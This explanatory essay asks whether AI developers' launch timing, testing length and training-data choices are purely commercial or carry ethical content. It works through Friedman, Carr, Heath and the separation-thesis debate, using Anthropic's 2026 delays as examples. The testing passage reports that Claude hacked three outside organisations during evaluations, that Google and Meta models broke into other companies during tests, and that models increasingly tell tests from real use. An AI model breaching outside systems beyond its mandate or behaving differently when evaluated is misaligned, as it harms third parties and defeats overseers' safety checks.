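# Whether an AI company can separate its commercial decisions from its ethical ones

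## What the claim says, and how an AI product reaches the public

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. For each model, people at the company decide what data to train it on, what behaviour to reward in training and when to release it to the public. They make these decisions while competing with other companies and spending investors' money, and most of the rules they follow on risk are voluntary.

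One view is that these decisions, including the launch date and the choice of training data, are commercial rather than ethical, like the advertising budget or the office lease. On this view, a company that gets them wrong may lose money but doesn't wrong anyone by doing so, and ethics matters only in extreme cases, such as fraud or a plainly dangerous product. The opposing view is that these choices are ethical, whatever the company calls them, because they put risks and costs on people who never agreed to bear them. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction.

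### Three readings of the claim

The claim that release timing (the decision when, and to whom, to make a model available) and data choices are "commercial, not ethical" has no canonical text. It can mean at least three things:

- *Classification*: the choice has no ethical content. Setting a launch date is not the kind of act that can be morally right or wrong.
- *Motive*: the company made the choice for commercial reasons, such as revenue or market share.
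- *Authority*: business managers should make the choice, rather than ethicists or regulators.

Only the first of these exempts the choice from moral judgement. It applies to AI the view that business and moral decisions are distinct kinds, which business ethicists call the separation thesis. Under the other two, the choice can still be an ethical one, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests to find out whether its new model helps people break into computer networks. When a rival announces a launch, the product managers cut the tests to three weeks so they can ship first. The choice is commercial in motive, because they made it for sales, and commercial in authority, because everyone agrees that they set launch dates. But a hospital that never bought the model now runs a somewhat higher risk that an intruder will use it against the hospital's network, and it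 is reasonable to ask whether the managers were entitled to raise that risk. They may have been, since three weeks may have been enough and a choice with ethical content can be permissible. The question still makes sense after everyone has agreed about motive and authority, so a defender of the classification reading needs a further argument.

Outsiders rarely have good evidence of the motives behind a company's decisions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his reason, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to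 improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had traded for less than two weeks, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the news.

The rise doesn't show that Amodei delayed for the money, and he may have expected a gain in reputation despite the cost. Similar suspicions had come up earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos because of its skill at hacking. TPI Media Group described a mix of alarm and scepticism, and pointed out that awe at the company's technology is good for its business. If motive determined whether a delay was ethical or commercial, the same delay could count as either, depending on what Amodei privately hoped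 for, even though people outside the company would face the same risk. His public position also seems to rule out the classification reading. ANI's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure* records that, at the stock-market debut on November 19, he promised to take as long as safety requires and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". That promise only makes sense if a launch can be wrong for reasons other than lost money.

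Developers already largely hold this authority, as Solaiman observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). This has some merit, since they are likely to know the system best, but Solaiman cautioned that understanding a system's wider effects takes expertise from many fields, which one organisation rarely has. Someone could also accept the authority reading because the choice is an ethical one, and hold that the best-informed people should make it. Company law offers a form that suits this position, the public benefit corporation. It is a for-profit company that leaves decisions with the board but requires directors to balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, though legal experts told NPR, for *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that the demands of a stock-market listing may still cloud decisions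 such as whether to delay a risky model. Amodei doesn't claim all the authority for companies. Ortutay reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license, and a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards.

### From raw data to a product on sale

Many choices precede the launch of an AI product, and both the commercial interest and the people affected change along the way. The stages below roughly follow those used by Bengio and colleagues. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

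**Collecting data.** Developers and the workers they hire gather text and images, clean them, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5, which went on sale in the European Union on July 23, 2026. Some of this came from public collections such as Common Crawl, a repository of web pages, and some from the company's own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies what it finds. Anthropic also paid rightsholders for licences, acquired physical texts, and used the output of other models and the chats and coding sessions of users who had allowed this or had sent in feedback.

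A model learns what it can do from its data, so the developer wants as much good data as it can get and would rather not pay for all of it. Its choices also affect the writers, photographers and programmers who made the material, and people whom somebody else described on a web page or in a chat. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep away, and Anthropic states that its crawler respects such requests "where appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, so the decision about what to leave in also affects people who could be harmed if someone later misuses the model.

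In **pre-training**, the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Idle chips are expensive, so a delay costs money even before there is anything to sell. Anthropic has committed to $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under agreements it can't cancel, according to figures in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, an opinion piece on the company's share offering.

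A model can affect outsiders before it is released. If the developer's security is poor, a thief could copy the model's weights, the learned settings that make it work, and use them to attack other people. Protecting the weights was one of the reasons Amodei gave for putting off the training run in November. Companies also use new models to help build the next ones, which can speed up development before any public release. Anthropic said at the same time that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in this way.

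Pre-training produces a base model, which is not yet much of a product. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, and also rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from people's preferences. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers and to try to provoke bad ones. Ordinary users also contribute when they click a thumbs-up button.

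The commercial aim is a product that people like, come back to and recommend. In its S-1, the registration document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they try Claude on their own and then press for it at work. The New Republic pairs this with the filing's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Because users are a party to the transaction, harm to them is not strictly an externality, though harm to their families or colleagues is. But a user's consent counts for less when neither the user nor the company knows how daily use affects people. The crowd workers are also affected, through their pay and the amount of unpleasant material they see at work.

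**Safety testing.** Developers govern this step with a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers report the tests and known risks of a released model in a document called a system card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates how much judgement goes into the tests. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers' findings contributed to "launch decision-making".

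Testing takes staff and computing power, and a product earns nothing until it is released. Anthropic warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. More time might not be enough, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Most of the people at risk are those whom a missed capability would harm later, but in 2026 some of the tests themselves caused harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Google and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other companies during cybersecurity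 tests.

When a company releases a model, it decides how much access to give and to whom, as well as when. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from a fully closed system that only the developer can use to a fully open one that anyone can download and inspect. Staged and hosted release are among the levels in between. Openness lets more outsiders audit a system but makes misuse harder to control. Anthropic released its September model in two forms at once. Fable 5.1 was released to everyone, with safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, was released to vetted individuals and organisations.

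AI companies are under pressure to release models early. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month. Amodei says that Anthropic had its first Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, held it back for fear of starting an arms race, and lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. This is his own account, reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, and it flatters the company. If he is right about the arms race, though, one company's launch affects both the people its own model might harm and those who live with the models that rivals then rush out.

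Pricing looks like the most purely commercial of these steps. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it charged $8 per million tokens a customer sends to the model and $40 per million tokens the model returns, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Google offered its Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of the month. Both firms have an interest in winning customers from each other, and a price cut is mostly a matter between seller and buyer. Pricing is therefore a better example for the classification reading than the launch date is. Even so, price affects how many people use a model, and so how widely any fault in it spreads and who cannot afford it.

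After launch, the developer monitors how people use the system and corrects what goes wrong. The feedback helps the business by showing what to improve, but a serious fault is expensive to fix. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment, and that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The company therefore has reason both to look for faults and to hope they are small. Monitoring can also expose what users typed, including information about other people.

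A fault harms the people who encounter it before it is corrected, and how much the correction helps depends on the kind of harm. An update can fix a wrong answer about train times for the next person who asks, but it can't retrieve records that an intruder has already copied from a hospital. Some economists would ask whether the harm is separable, meaning that someone can prevent or undo it separately from the activity that earns the profit, at a cost that makes doing so worthwhile.

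## The case for separation: business choices within ethical limits

Arguments for keeping ethics out of business decisions are much older than AI. The best known is by the economist Milton Friedman. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) took for granted that managers must respect some ethical limits, and argued about whose aims they should serve within those limits. People often remember this as the broader claim that business has nothing to do with ethics.

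### Friedman: managers as agents

According to Friedman, an executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish. That usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". But people sometimes set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager should then aim at good services rather than profit. The argument is therefore about loyalty to the owners' purpose, and profit matters because most owners want it.

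The executive also has duties of her own, to her family, her conscience or her country. She can spend her own money and time on these, refuse to work for certain companies, or resign. Friedman objects to her spending the company's money on them. Suppose she spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires and more than is good for the company. The money has to come from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices, or from employees through lower wages. Friedman compares this to a tax. The executive, whom nobody elected, decides by herself whom to tax, how much to take and what to spend it on. In a democracy, these are jobs for a government with a legislature and courts to check it.

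He also doubted that she would do them well. If she holds down her prices to help fight inflation, her customers may just spend the savings on something else, or her company may produce less at the lower price and cause a shortage. Her experience making and selling products doesn't prepare her to predict which will happen, or to decide what share of the cost her company ought to bear. An AI executive who held back a product to protect people's jobs would likewise have to predict which jobs the product threatens, whether a rival would sell something similar anyway, and what customers would lose in the meantime.

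Friedman was also suspicious of talk about social responsibility. A large employer in a small town might pay for local amenities to help it recruit staff, and present the spending as a good deed. He admitted that he couldn't consistently tell managers to stop making such claims, since that would be asking them to give up profit for the good of society. But he admired owners who refused to make them because they thought it came close to fraud. On this view, there was nothing wrong with Anthropic's shares rising after it announced its delay in November 2026, but the company shouldn't describe a delay as a sacrifice if it expects to profit from it.

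The comparison with a tax works best for charity, where the executive gives away money that shareholders could have given themselves. It is less clear for pollution because, as Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales object in a paper that ProMarket summarises, shareholders usually can't undo pollution as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. The comparison works badly for the invented developer that cut its security tests from six weeks to three. Its shareholders gain while a hospital that never bought the model runs a higher risk of a break-in, so if anyone is imposing a tax without representation, it is the executive who cut the tests.

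Friedman's own defence of markets supports the same conclusion. He valued markets because they rest on unanimity, meaning that all cooperation is voluntary and anyone who doesn't benefit can stay out. The hospital doesn't have that choice. Friedman accepted that unanimity is sometimes impossible and that people have to settle those cases through politics. So where a business choice endangers outsiders, his position depends almost entirely on how good the law and the "ethical custom" are.

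### Carr: business as a game

Albert Carr made a bolder argument in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Chicago Booth's *Is Lying Part of Business?* reproduces a passage in which he compared business with poker, which "calls for distrust of the other fellow" and rewards players who hide their strength and intentions. Carr saw no reason to think less of business for this, since nobody thinks less of poker. In the extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he argues that business has "the impersonal character of a game" and therefore an ethics of its own. He thought that a company that stays within the law can plan solely for profit, and that its decisions are then questions of strategy rather than ethics. This is close to the classification reading.

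A teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, separates Carr's factual claims from his moral ones. The factual claims are that business people often break ordinary moral rules, such as the rule to tell the whole truth, that most of them accept this, and that a company that refuses to do it is at a serious disadvantage. The moral claim, that these practices are legitimate, doesn't follow from the factual claims alone, since a bad practice can also be common and hard to give up. Carr's argument therefore depends on his comparison with poker, where bluffing is fair because everyone at the table knows that the others bluff and has agreed to play.

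AI companies do have roughly this relationship with each other. If one keeps its launch date secret, or lets a rival believe that its next model is months away, the rival expects this and probably does the same. But the hospital isn't a player in this game, and neither are the people who read a system card, because they take it to be a report. Cutting the tests also differs from bluffing because it changes how much danger people are in, while a bluff changes only what they believe.

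Friedman would have rejected part of this as well, because he held that the rules of the game require competition "without deception or fraud". The two classic defences of profit-seeking therefore differ on whether a company may deceive people at all.

### The argument from permissible options

A modern defender of separation needs neither the tax argument nor the poker analogy. Ethics and law rule out some actions, such as lying about a test result or launching a model with a fault the company knows is dangerous. The permissible options are those that meet every ethical requirement. None of them wrongs anyone, so the company can pick whichever earns the most.

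Suppose a developer has finished its tests, fixed the faults it found and warned everyone it ought to warn. It can launch on Tuesday or Thursday, and the marketing team prefers Tuesday because a rival is holding an event on Wednesday. If outsiders face the same risk on either day, the choice is commercial, and the ethics committee doesn't need to meet about it.

This assumes that ethics usually leaves more than one option open, as most people believe. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity and spends some of the rest on a holiday could have given more, but few would say that she acted wrongly. A strict utilitarian disagrees, because strict utilitarianism permits only the option with the best consequences overall. Unless two options tied for best, the developer would have nothing left to decide on commercial grounds. If an extra two days of access would help users, it would have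 a duty to launch on Tuesday. That standard would also forbid the holiday, so anyone who rejects it for private life has a reason to reject it for companies.

The argument is more modest than the separation thesis. Tuesday and Thursday are both acceptable only because of the facts of this case. If the security team were going on holiday on Thursday evening, nobody would be there to repair a fault that users found on Friday, so the developer should launch on Tuesday or find cover. A company therefore can't conclude that launch dates in general are commercial decisions. It has to check the particular dates first, which is a moral task.

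When a choice passes the ethical check, treating it as commercial has several advantages. Owners can hold a manager to account more easily for profit alone than for profit and a dozen social aims, because a manager with many aims can excuse a failure at one by pointing to another. The decision stays with the people who know about customers and prices. The company can say honestly that it cut a price to win customers from a rival, without claiming that it acted to benefit humanity. Separation also helps the company act ethically, since debating the morality of every launch date would leave less attention for safety tests.

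### Heath: which profits are legitimate

The argument from permissible options leaves open which options are unethical. The philosopher Joseph Heath tries to derive the answer from the reasons for having markets. Rauterberg (2016), reviewing Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, contrasts Heath's view with two standard ones. Under shareholder theory, the leading view in corporate law, managers should pursue profit within the law. Under stakeholder theory, the leading view in business ethics, they should balance the interests of everyone the company affects, including employees, suppliers, consumers and the wider society.

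An earlier paper, *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (Heath, 2004), describes how people come to think of business as amoral. Economics students learn that people in markets act out of self-interest, so they see profit-seeking as selfish. Since morality restrains selfishness, business then seems to lie outside morality. But a manager who makes money for shareholders is working for other people, as Friedman's account of her job shows, so it's fair to ask what justifies telling her to maximise their profit.

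Heath's answer relies on a standard result in economics. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. These conditions include well-informed buyers and sellers, no company with the power to set prices on its own, and no externalities. If they hold, a company can make money only by offering people something they want at a price rivals can't beat. In real markets, companies can also make money by imposing costs on outsiders, selling goods whose defects only they know about, or shutting out competitors. Heath holds that companies may profit from competing well but not from these market failures, even where it is legal.

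Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists the rules that he derives from this. Companies should:

- minimise negative externalities
- reduce information asymmetries (cases where one side of a deal knows much more than the other)
- not exploit the fact that a company has many scattered owners, who can't easily watch its managers
- not put up barriers that keep new competitors out
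- not oppose regulation that would correct a market's imperfections
- not seek tariffs or other protection
- not behave opportunistically.

Friedman would have agreed with some of these. But he considered spending more to reduce pollution than the law requires an illegitimate tax unless it also served the company, whereas Heath thinks it can be a duty. Friedman's essay also has no rule against fighting regulation. In *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, Mejia and Mass (2024) review a later book in which Heath extends the approach from managers to economic actors in general. The approach would therefore also apply to the investors who press an AI company to launch.

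Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the developer that cut its tests to three weeks, each further week would cost the company and its waiting customers $15 million between them. The fourth week would prevent an expected $50 million of harm to outsiders, the fifth $20 million and the sixth $5 million. A manager who looks only at profit, and whose company isn't liable for the harm, has no reason to pay for even the fourth week. A company that had to bear all the harm itself would pay for the fourth and fifth weeks but not the sixth, which costs more than it saves. By stopping at three weeks instead of five, the company and its customers save $30 million and leave outsiders with $70 million of expected harm. On Heath's approach that $30 million is not a legitimate gain, because it exists only while outsiders bear the harm. But if "minimise" means what efficiency requires, the approach requires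 five weeks of testing rather than the full six.

The rule about information applies here too. The company knows that it halved the testing time and its customers don't, so they may pay the price of a thoroughly tested model for one that isn't. The company could fix this by publishing the length of the tests in the system card, so that customers could decide whether to buy. This would do little for the hospital, which isn't a customer. If a legislature proposed a minimum testing period that would correct the problem, the company would have a duty not to lobby against it.

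In practice nobody has figures like these, and Heath's critics have deeper objections. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that his approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. An AI example might be a translator who loses her income because a model does the work for less. Her loss comes from a change in prices, which economists don't normally count as a market failure, so Heath's rules don't protect her. The paper also argues that in real markets the approach demands too much if companies are supposed to bring about efficiency, and too little if they give up on it. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, denies that the approach applies to real markets at all.

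An economic result that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956 shows why real markets are a problem. If one condition for efficiency fails and can't be restored, satisfying the others may not help and can make things worse. Suppose a careful developer tests for five weeks while a careless rival stops at three. If customers move to the rival, outsiders could be in more danger than if both had launched early. To know whether this will happen, the manager has to predict how the whole market will behave, which is the kind of prediction Friedman thought she was bad at. That makes Heath's rules hard to apply when rivals ignore them. This difficulty doesn't make the $30 million a legitimate profit, and a company that wants to launch can easily believe that its rivals would have done the same.

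### What the limits have to be like

Friedman, Heath and defenders of permissible options all let companies pursue profit within limits. How much freedom this justifies depends on whether the limits are complete, set by someone other than the company that profits, and suited to a technology that keeps changing.

Even small gaps in ethical rules can matter, because a company that maximises profit doesn't choose at random from the options the rules allow. Suppose the rules allow a developer ten launch plans. Nine are harmless, and the tenth is harmful but also the most profitable, because it skips an expensive test. A developer choosing at random would pick the harmful plan one time in ten, but one that maximises profit would pick it every time. Rules with a few small gaps can therefore work badly for companies that look for gaps, even if they work well for people who don't.

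Independence is a problem in AI because developers write many of their own limits, in their safety frameworks. Friedman complained that an executive who pursues social aims acts as legislator, executive and judge at once. The same complaint applies to a company that sets its own threshold for danger, runs its own tests and then rules that its model has passed. Handing these jobs to a government helps only if the government is independent of the companies. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* criticises Heath for treating rent-seeking, the pursuit of profit through political favours, as a market failure, and argues that when it harms society the failure is the government's. For example, a large AI company might support, and help to write, a licensing rule that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't.

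Friedman's argument is especially hard to apply to new technology, because customs take time to form. People have long agreed that it's wrong to water down milk or fake accounts, but there is no custom about how many weeks a developer should spend finding out whether its model helps people break into computer networks. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it doesn't fully understand how regular use affects people. A company can't show that it has met every ethical requirement about a harm that nobody has measured, unless the requirements include a rule for acting in ignorance, such as a duty to start with a small release. That rule would apply even to launches that the company had treated as marketing decisions.

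Friedman thought that people who call a problem too urgent to wait for politics have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. A defender of separation can make the same argument about AI. If three weeks of tests are too few, the legislature should require every developer to do more. A law would also bind careless rivals, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers by obeying it. Voters could remove the legislators who passed it. A manager who invents her own standard might set it too high and keep a useful product from people who need it.

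These are good reasons to want a law, but the manager has to decide before there is one. Friedman's reply also fits pollution in 1970 better than it fits AI. The public could see the smoke and had argued about it for years. A developer may find a dangerous capability in its model a month before launch, when nobody outside the company has heard of it, and legislators can't have rejected a rule against a danger they didn't know existed. So a defender of separation who wants better law must also want companies to disclose what they find and not oppose corrective regulation, as Heath's rules demand. A company that lobbies against a testing requirement can't use the lack of one to justify not testing.

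The defender could also appeal to ethical custom, the other half of Friedman's limits. Customs against endangering strangers for money existed long before computers, and perhaps they already cover a developer that halves its security tests. If so, a manager who insists on adequate tests isn't taxing the shareholders, who never had a right to profits made by breaking the rules. Friedman's comments on pollution suggest that he read custom more narrowly. On his reading, the hospital has no protection until a legislature acts. On the broader reading, it is protected now, but a launch decision becomes an ethical one whenever the timing changes the risk to outsiders. The marketing team can then choose only between dates that carry the same risk.

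## The argument that every business decision has ethical content

According to the argument from permissible options, ethics doesn't decide some of the marketing team's choices, such as the choice between two launch dates that carry the same risk. The business ethicist R. Edward Freeman, best known for stakeholder theory, thinks every business decision has ethical content. In *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory* (1994), he attacked the separation thesis, which holds that people can discuss business and ethics separately, so that "sentences like, 'x is a business decision' have no moral content". The thesis also holds that calling something a moral decision implies that it has no business content.

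Freeman was trying to get rid of the stakeholder paradox. Managers seem to owe special loyalty to shareholders, so it can look illegitimate for them to give moral weight to employees or neighbours for their own sake, but ignoring these people looks wrong too. Freeman argued that the paradox depends on the separation thesis, which treats running a company and caring about other people as separate activities, so that a manager has to stop doing one to do the other. If other people's interests are part of business from the start, she has conflicting duties, as most adults do, and there is no special paradox. Freeman also called the thesis "nicely self-serving to business and ethics academics", presumably because it lets each group avoid learning the other's subject.

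### Freeman's reasons

His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every business decision affects someone, such as a customer, an employee, a supplier or a neighbour.
2. When a decision affects someone, it makes sense to ask who gains from it, whom it harms and whose rights are at stake.
3. These are moral questions.

So almost every business decision has moral content, in the sense that people can sensibly ask moral questions about it.

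*Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) supports the first step. It describes business as putting together a deal in which customers, suppliers, employees, communities, managers and shareholders all keep benefiting. If one group stops benefiting, it leaves or asks politicians to step in. Managers therefore have to consider the legitimate interests of everyone who can affect the company or be affected by it. The company can affect the hospital that never bought the AI model, but the hospital isn't part of the deal, because it never joined and can't leave.

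The word "almost" allows for decisions that affect hardly anyone, such as the font of an internal memo. The choice between the two equally risky launch dates is different because someone can ask whether either date leaves anyone worse off, even though the answer turns out to be no. In Freeman's sense, the choice has moral content but raises no moral problem. He and the defender of permissible options could therefore agree about what the marketing team may do and disagree only about how to describe it.

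The separation thesis treats business as an exception to the rest of life, so Freeman can refute it by showing that business isn't one. He doesn't need business to be morally special. His argument therefore works even if moral content means only that moral questions make sense, in which case nearly everything people do has it, including choosing what to have for lunch. A critic might call the argument trivial for that reason, but it would still refute the thesis.

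Freeman and colleagues' second argument is that the case for maximising shareholder value is a moral one, although economists often present it as a neutral, scientific account of what companies are for. Anyone who says that managers *should* maximise shareholder value because shareholders own the company is making a moral claim about property and loyalty. Freeman and colleagues accept that shareholders have rights, but only prima facie ones, meaning that other people's rights can outweigh them, and they deny that these rights justify limiting anyone else's freedom without consent. Friedman appealed to the manager's duty to her employers and Carr to the players' consent. Both gave moral reasons for leaving morality out of particular decisions, which is consistent but means that those decisions were never outside ethics.

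They also claim that the shareholder view does practical damage, because a manager who believes her only duty is to make money finds it easier to excuse harm to workers or suppliers. They point to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth, but acknowledge that defenders of shareholder value deplore what happened there. Three scandals are weak evidence, because many other companies with the same outlook had none.

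### Sandberg's versions of the thesis

By 2008 most business ethicists seemed to agree with Freeman that the separation thesis was false. But the philosopher Joakim Sandberg pointed out in *Understanding the Separation Thesis* (2008) that they didn't agree on what the thesis was. He distinguished nine versions, some semantic, some empirical, some reformative and some normative. He concluded that the thesis is more or less trivially false on some readings, but that on others its critics need to give more evidence or argument.

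A **semantic** version is about what words mean. Freeman's wording suggests one, on which "business decision" means a decision without moral content, much as "bachelor" means an unmarried man. If so, "cutting the tests was a business decision, and it was wrong" would contradict itself, as "he's a married bachelor" does. It doesn't, since people often say this sort of thing about companies and others understand them. A milder semantic claim, that "profitable" doesn't mean "right", is true. A manager who proves that the early launch was profitable has therefore not yet addressed whether it was right.

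An **empirical** version is about how people in business think. The developer's staff might spend forty minutes of the launch meeting on the rival's announcement and none on who could misuse the model. Researchers can find out how common this is by watching meetings and interviewing managers, and the answer may vary from company to company. Freeman can't reject every claim of this kind, because he and his colleagues cite research in which managers had difficulty seeing the moral side of their work and preferred to describe it in financial terms. Part of their complaint is that too many managers keep business and ethics apart.

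**Reformative** versions propose a change in how people speak, think or organise their work. The developer might decide that its product managers will discuss only sales and a separate group will discuss only risk, so that neither weakens the other's judgement. It could adopt this rule because it believes that launches have moral content, so Freeman's three steps don't count against the rule. A critic would have to show that the rule works badly, for example because nobody with power over the launch reads what the risk group writes.

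Finally, a **normative** version is a claim about what companies may or ought to do, for example that the developer may test for as short a time as it likes, provided that it breaks no law. Someone who believes this can admit that the hospital now runs a higher risk and that it makes sense to ask whether that was permissible, but still answer that it was. Freeman's argument shows that the question is fair, but to show that this answer is mistaken he needs a further moral premise, such as that being in business doesn't cancel the duty not to endanger strangers. Heath's account of illegitimate profits is one attempt to supply such a premise.

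The distinctions are useful because it's easy to slide from one version to another. A manager may begin with the empirical point that everyone at the meeting treated the launch date as a commercial matter, and end with the normative point that they had no duty to treat it as anything else. "It was a business decision" fits both, so she and her listeners may not notice that she skipped the argument connecting them.

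Sandberg's ninth version caused the most trouble. On this version, business and ethics differ at least to the extent that descriptive matters differ from normative ones. An accountant can check the descriptive claim that a fourth week of tests would cost $15 million, but the accounts can't settle the normative claim that the company ought to pay for it. Sandberg accepted this version because he found the distinction between facts and values intuitive.

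### The replies in *Business Ethics Quarterly*

The journal that published Sandberg's article printed three responses later that year. In *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis*, Harris and Freeman (2008) replied that the ninth version was the one critics had meant to reject. They think business cannot be separated from ethics because facts and values are "entangled", a term they take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Their main example, also from Putnam, is the word "cruel", which both describes how someone treats people and condemns it. Similarly, an engineer who says that a model is "ready for release" is reporting test results and judging that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a colleague could accept every result and still deny that the model is ready.

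Harris and Freeman extend the point from words to practices. They ask whether a company that gives someone a job has provided economic value or moral value, and how anyone could disentangle the two. The job may well have both kinds of value, but people can still tell them apart. Someone who says that a job pays well but humiliates the people who do it has assessed its economic and moral value separately.

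They don't need such a strong claim, though. Even someone who firmly distinguishes facts from values can doubt that any real decision involves only commercial considerations, and that is the question that matters for a company's choices. The ninth version sorts considerations rather than decisions. The $15 million is a fact, but the developer can't decide from facts alone whether to run the fourth week of tests. It also needs a view about what is worth paying for. A defender of separation might fairly say that wanting profit is only an aim, not a moral claim, but whether the company may pursue that aim to the hospital's detriment is a moral question. Sandberg can therefore keep his ninth version, but it doesn't help a company that wants its launch dates exempt from moral judgement.

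Harris and Freeman are more persuasive about what happens when people try to keep values out of business theory. A theory that gives companies the single objective of maximising profit still contains values, because it ranks some people's interests above others'. Calling such a theory neutral makes the ranking harder to see and challenge. Citing the management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal and others, they add that people tend to act on the theories they learn, so describing managers as purely self-interested may help make them so.

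Harris and Freeman also insist that the separation thesis "cuts both ways". Discussions of ethics often lack a detailed account of how companies create value, and are worse for it. An ethics committee would make this mistake if it demanded six months of tests without asking what the tests cost, or what customers would go without in the meantime. They still allow some division of labour. An economist can study prices without giving a full account of fairness, and a philosopher can study fairness without describing world trade, so long as neither concludes that the two subjects are really separate.

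In *The Separation Thesis* (2008), John Dienhart argued that it is a logical mistake to start by asking how business and ethics might be separated. If we ask instead how they are connected, he thought, we find that business is a proper subset of ethics, so every business matter is an ethical matter, though many ethical matters, such as a promise to a child, have nothing to do with business. Dienhart thought this would remove the seemingly hopeless conflict between a manager's financial and ethical responsibilities. Her duty to investors becomes one ethical duty among others, and she can weigh it against her duty to the hospital much as a doctor weighs the needs of two patients. He also thought it cast Friedman's defence of profit in a better light, as a view about what business contributes to society.

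The subset view is tidy, but it doesn't tell a manager which duty matters more. Dienhart's critics might also point out that if meeting a sales target counts as an ethical duty, a manager who has always put sales first can say she was doing the right thing all along. The view avoids this risk only when people remember that some duties are much weaker than others.

Wempe (2008) admired the precision with which Sandberg had separated the nine versions of the separation thesis, but thought the exercise premature and perhaps superfluous. In his view, business ethicists had borrowed phrases like "the rejection of the separation thesis" from more established disciplines without considering whether they suited their own. He may be right about the academic field, but the distinctions are of some use outside it, because a company that defends a launch as a business decision should give its critics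 different evidence depending on which version it means.

Sandberg replied that the three responses supported his original point, because the respondents understood the thesis in different ways. Harris and Freeman took it to be about facts and values, and Dienhart about how two domains overlap. Their disagreement is good evidence of confusion, but it doesn't support the separation thesis, because people can disagree about what exactly a false claim means and each be right to reject their own version of it.

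In 2011 Miguel Alzola argued that neither separation nor integration is entirely accurate, and that both may confuse the people business ethicists write for. He was writing about academic research, where some scholars wanted to merge the study of how companies behave with the study of how they should. Alzola proposed to reconcile the two, so that each kept its own identity and methods but recognised the limits they place on each other. In an AI company, engineers would measure how often a model helps an intruder, without treating that measurement as a decision about what rate is acceptable. Whoever set the acceptable rate would have to respect the engineers' findings. This seems a better model for a safety review than full integration, which could make it hard to tell whether a reassuring report reflected the evidence or somebody's tolerance for risk. It doesn't support the view that a launch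 has no ethical content, because Alzola was separating kinds of inquiry rather than kinds of decision.

### What ethical content does and doesn't settle

Freeman's argument refutes the claim that business decisions are a separate kind, exempt from moral judgement. But it settles very little about any particular choice, so it doesn't vindicate critics of AI companies.

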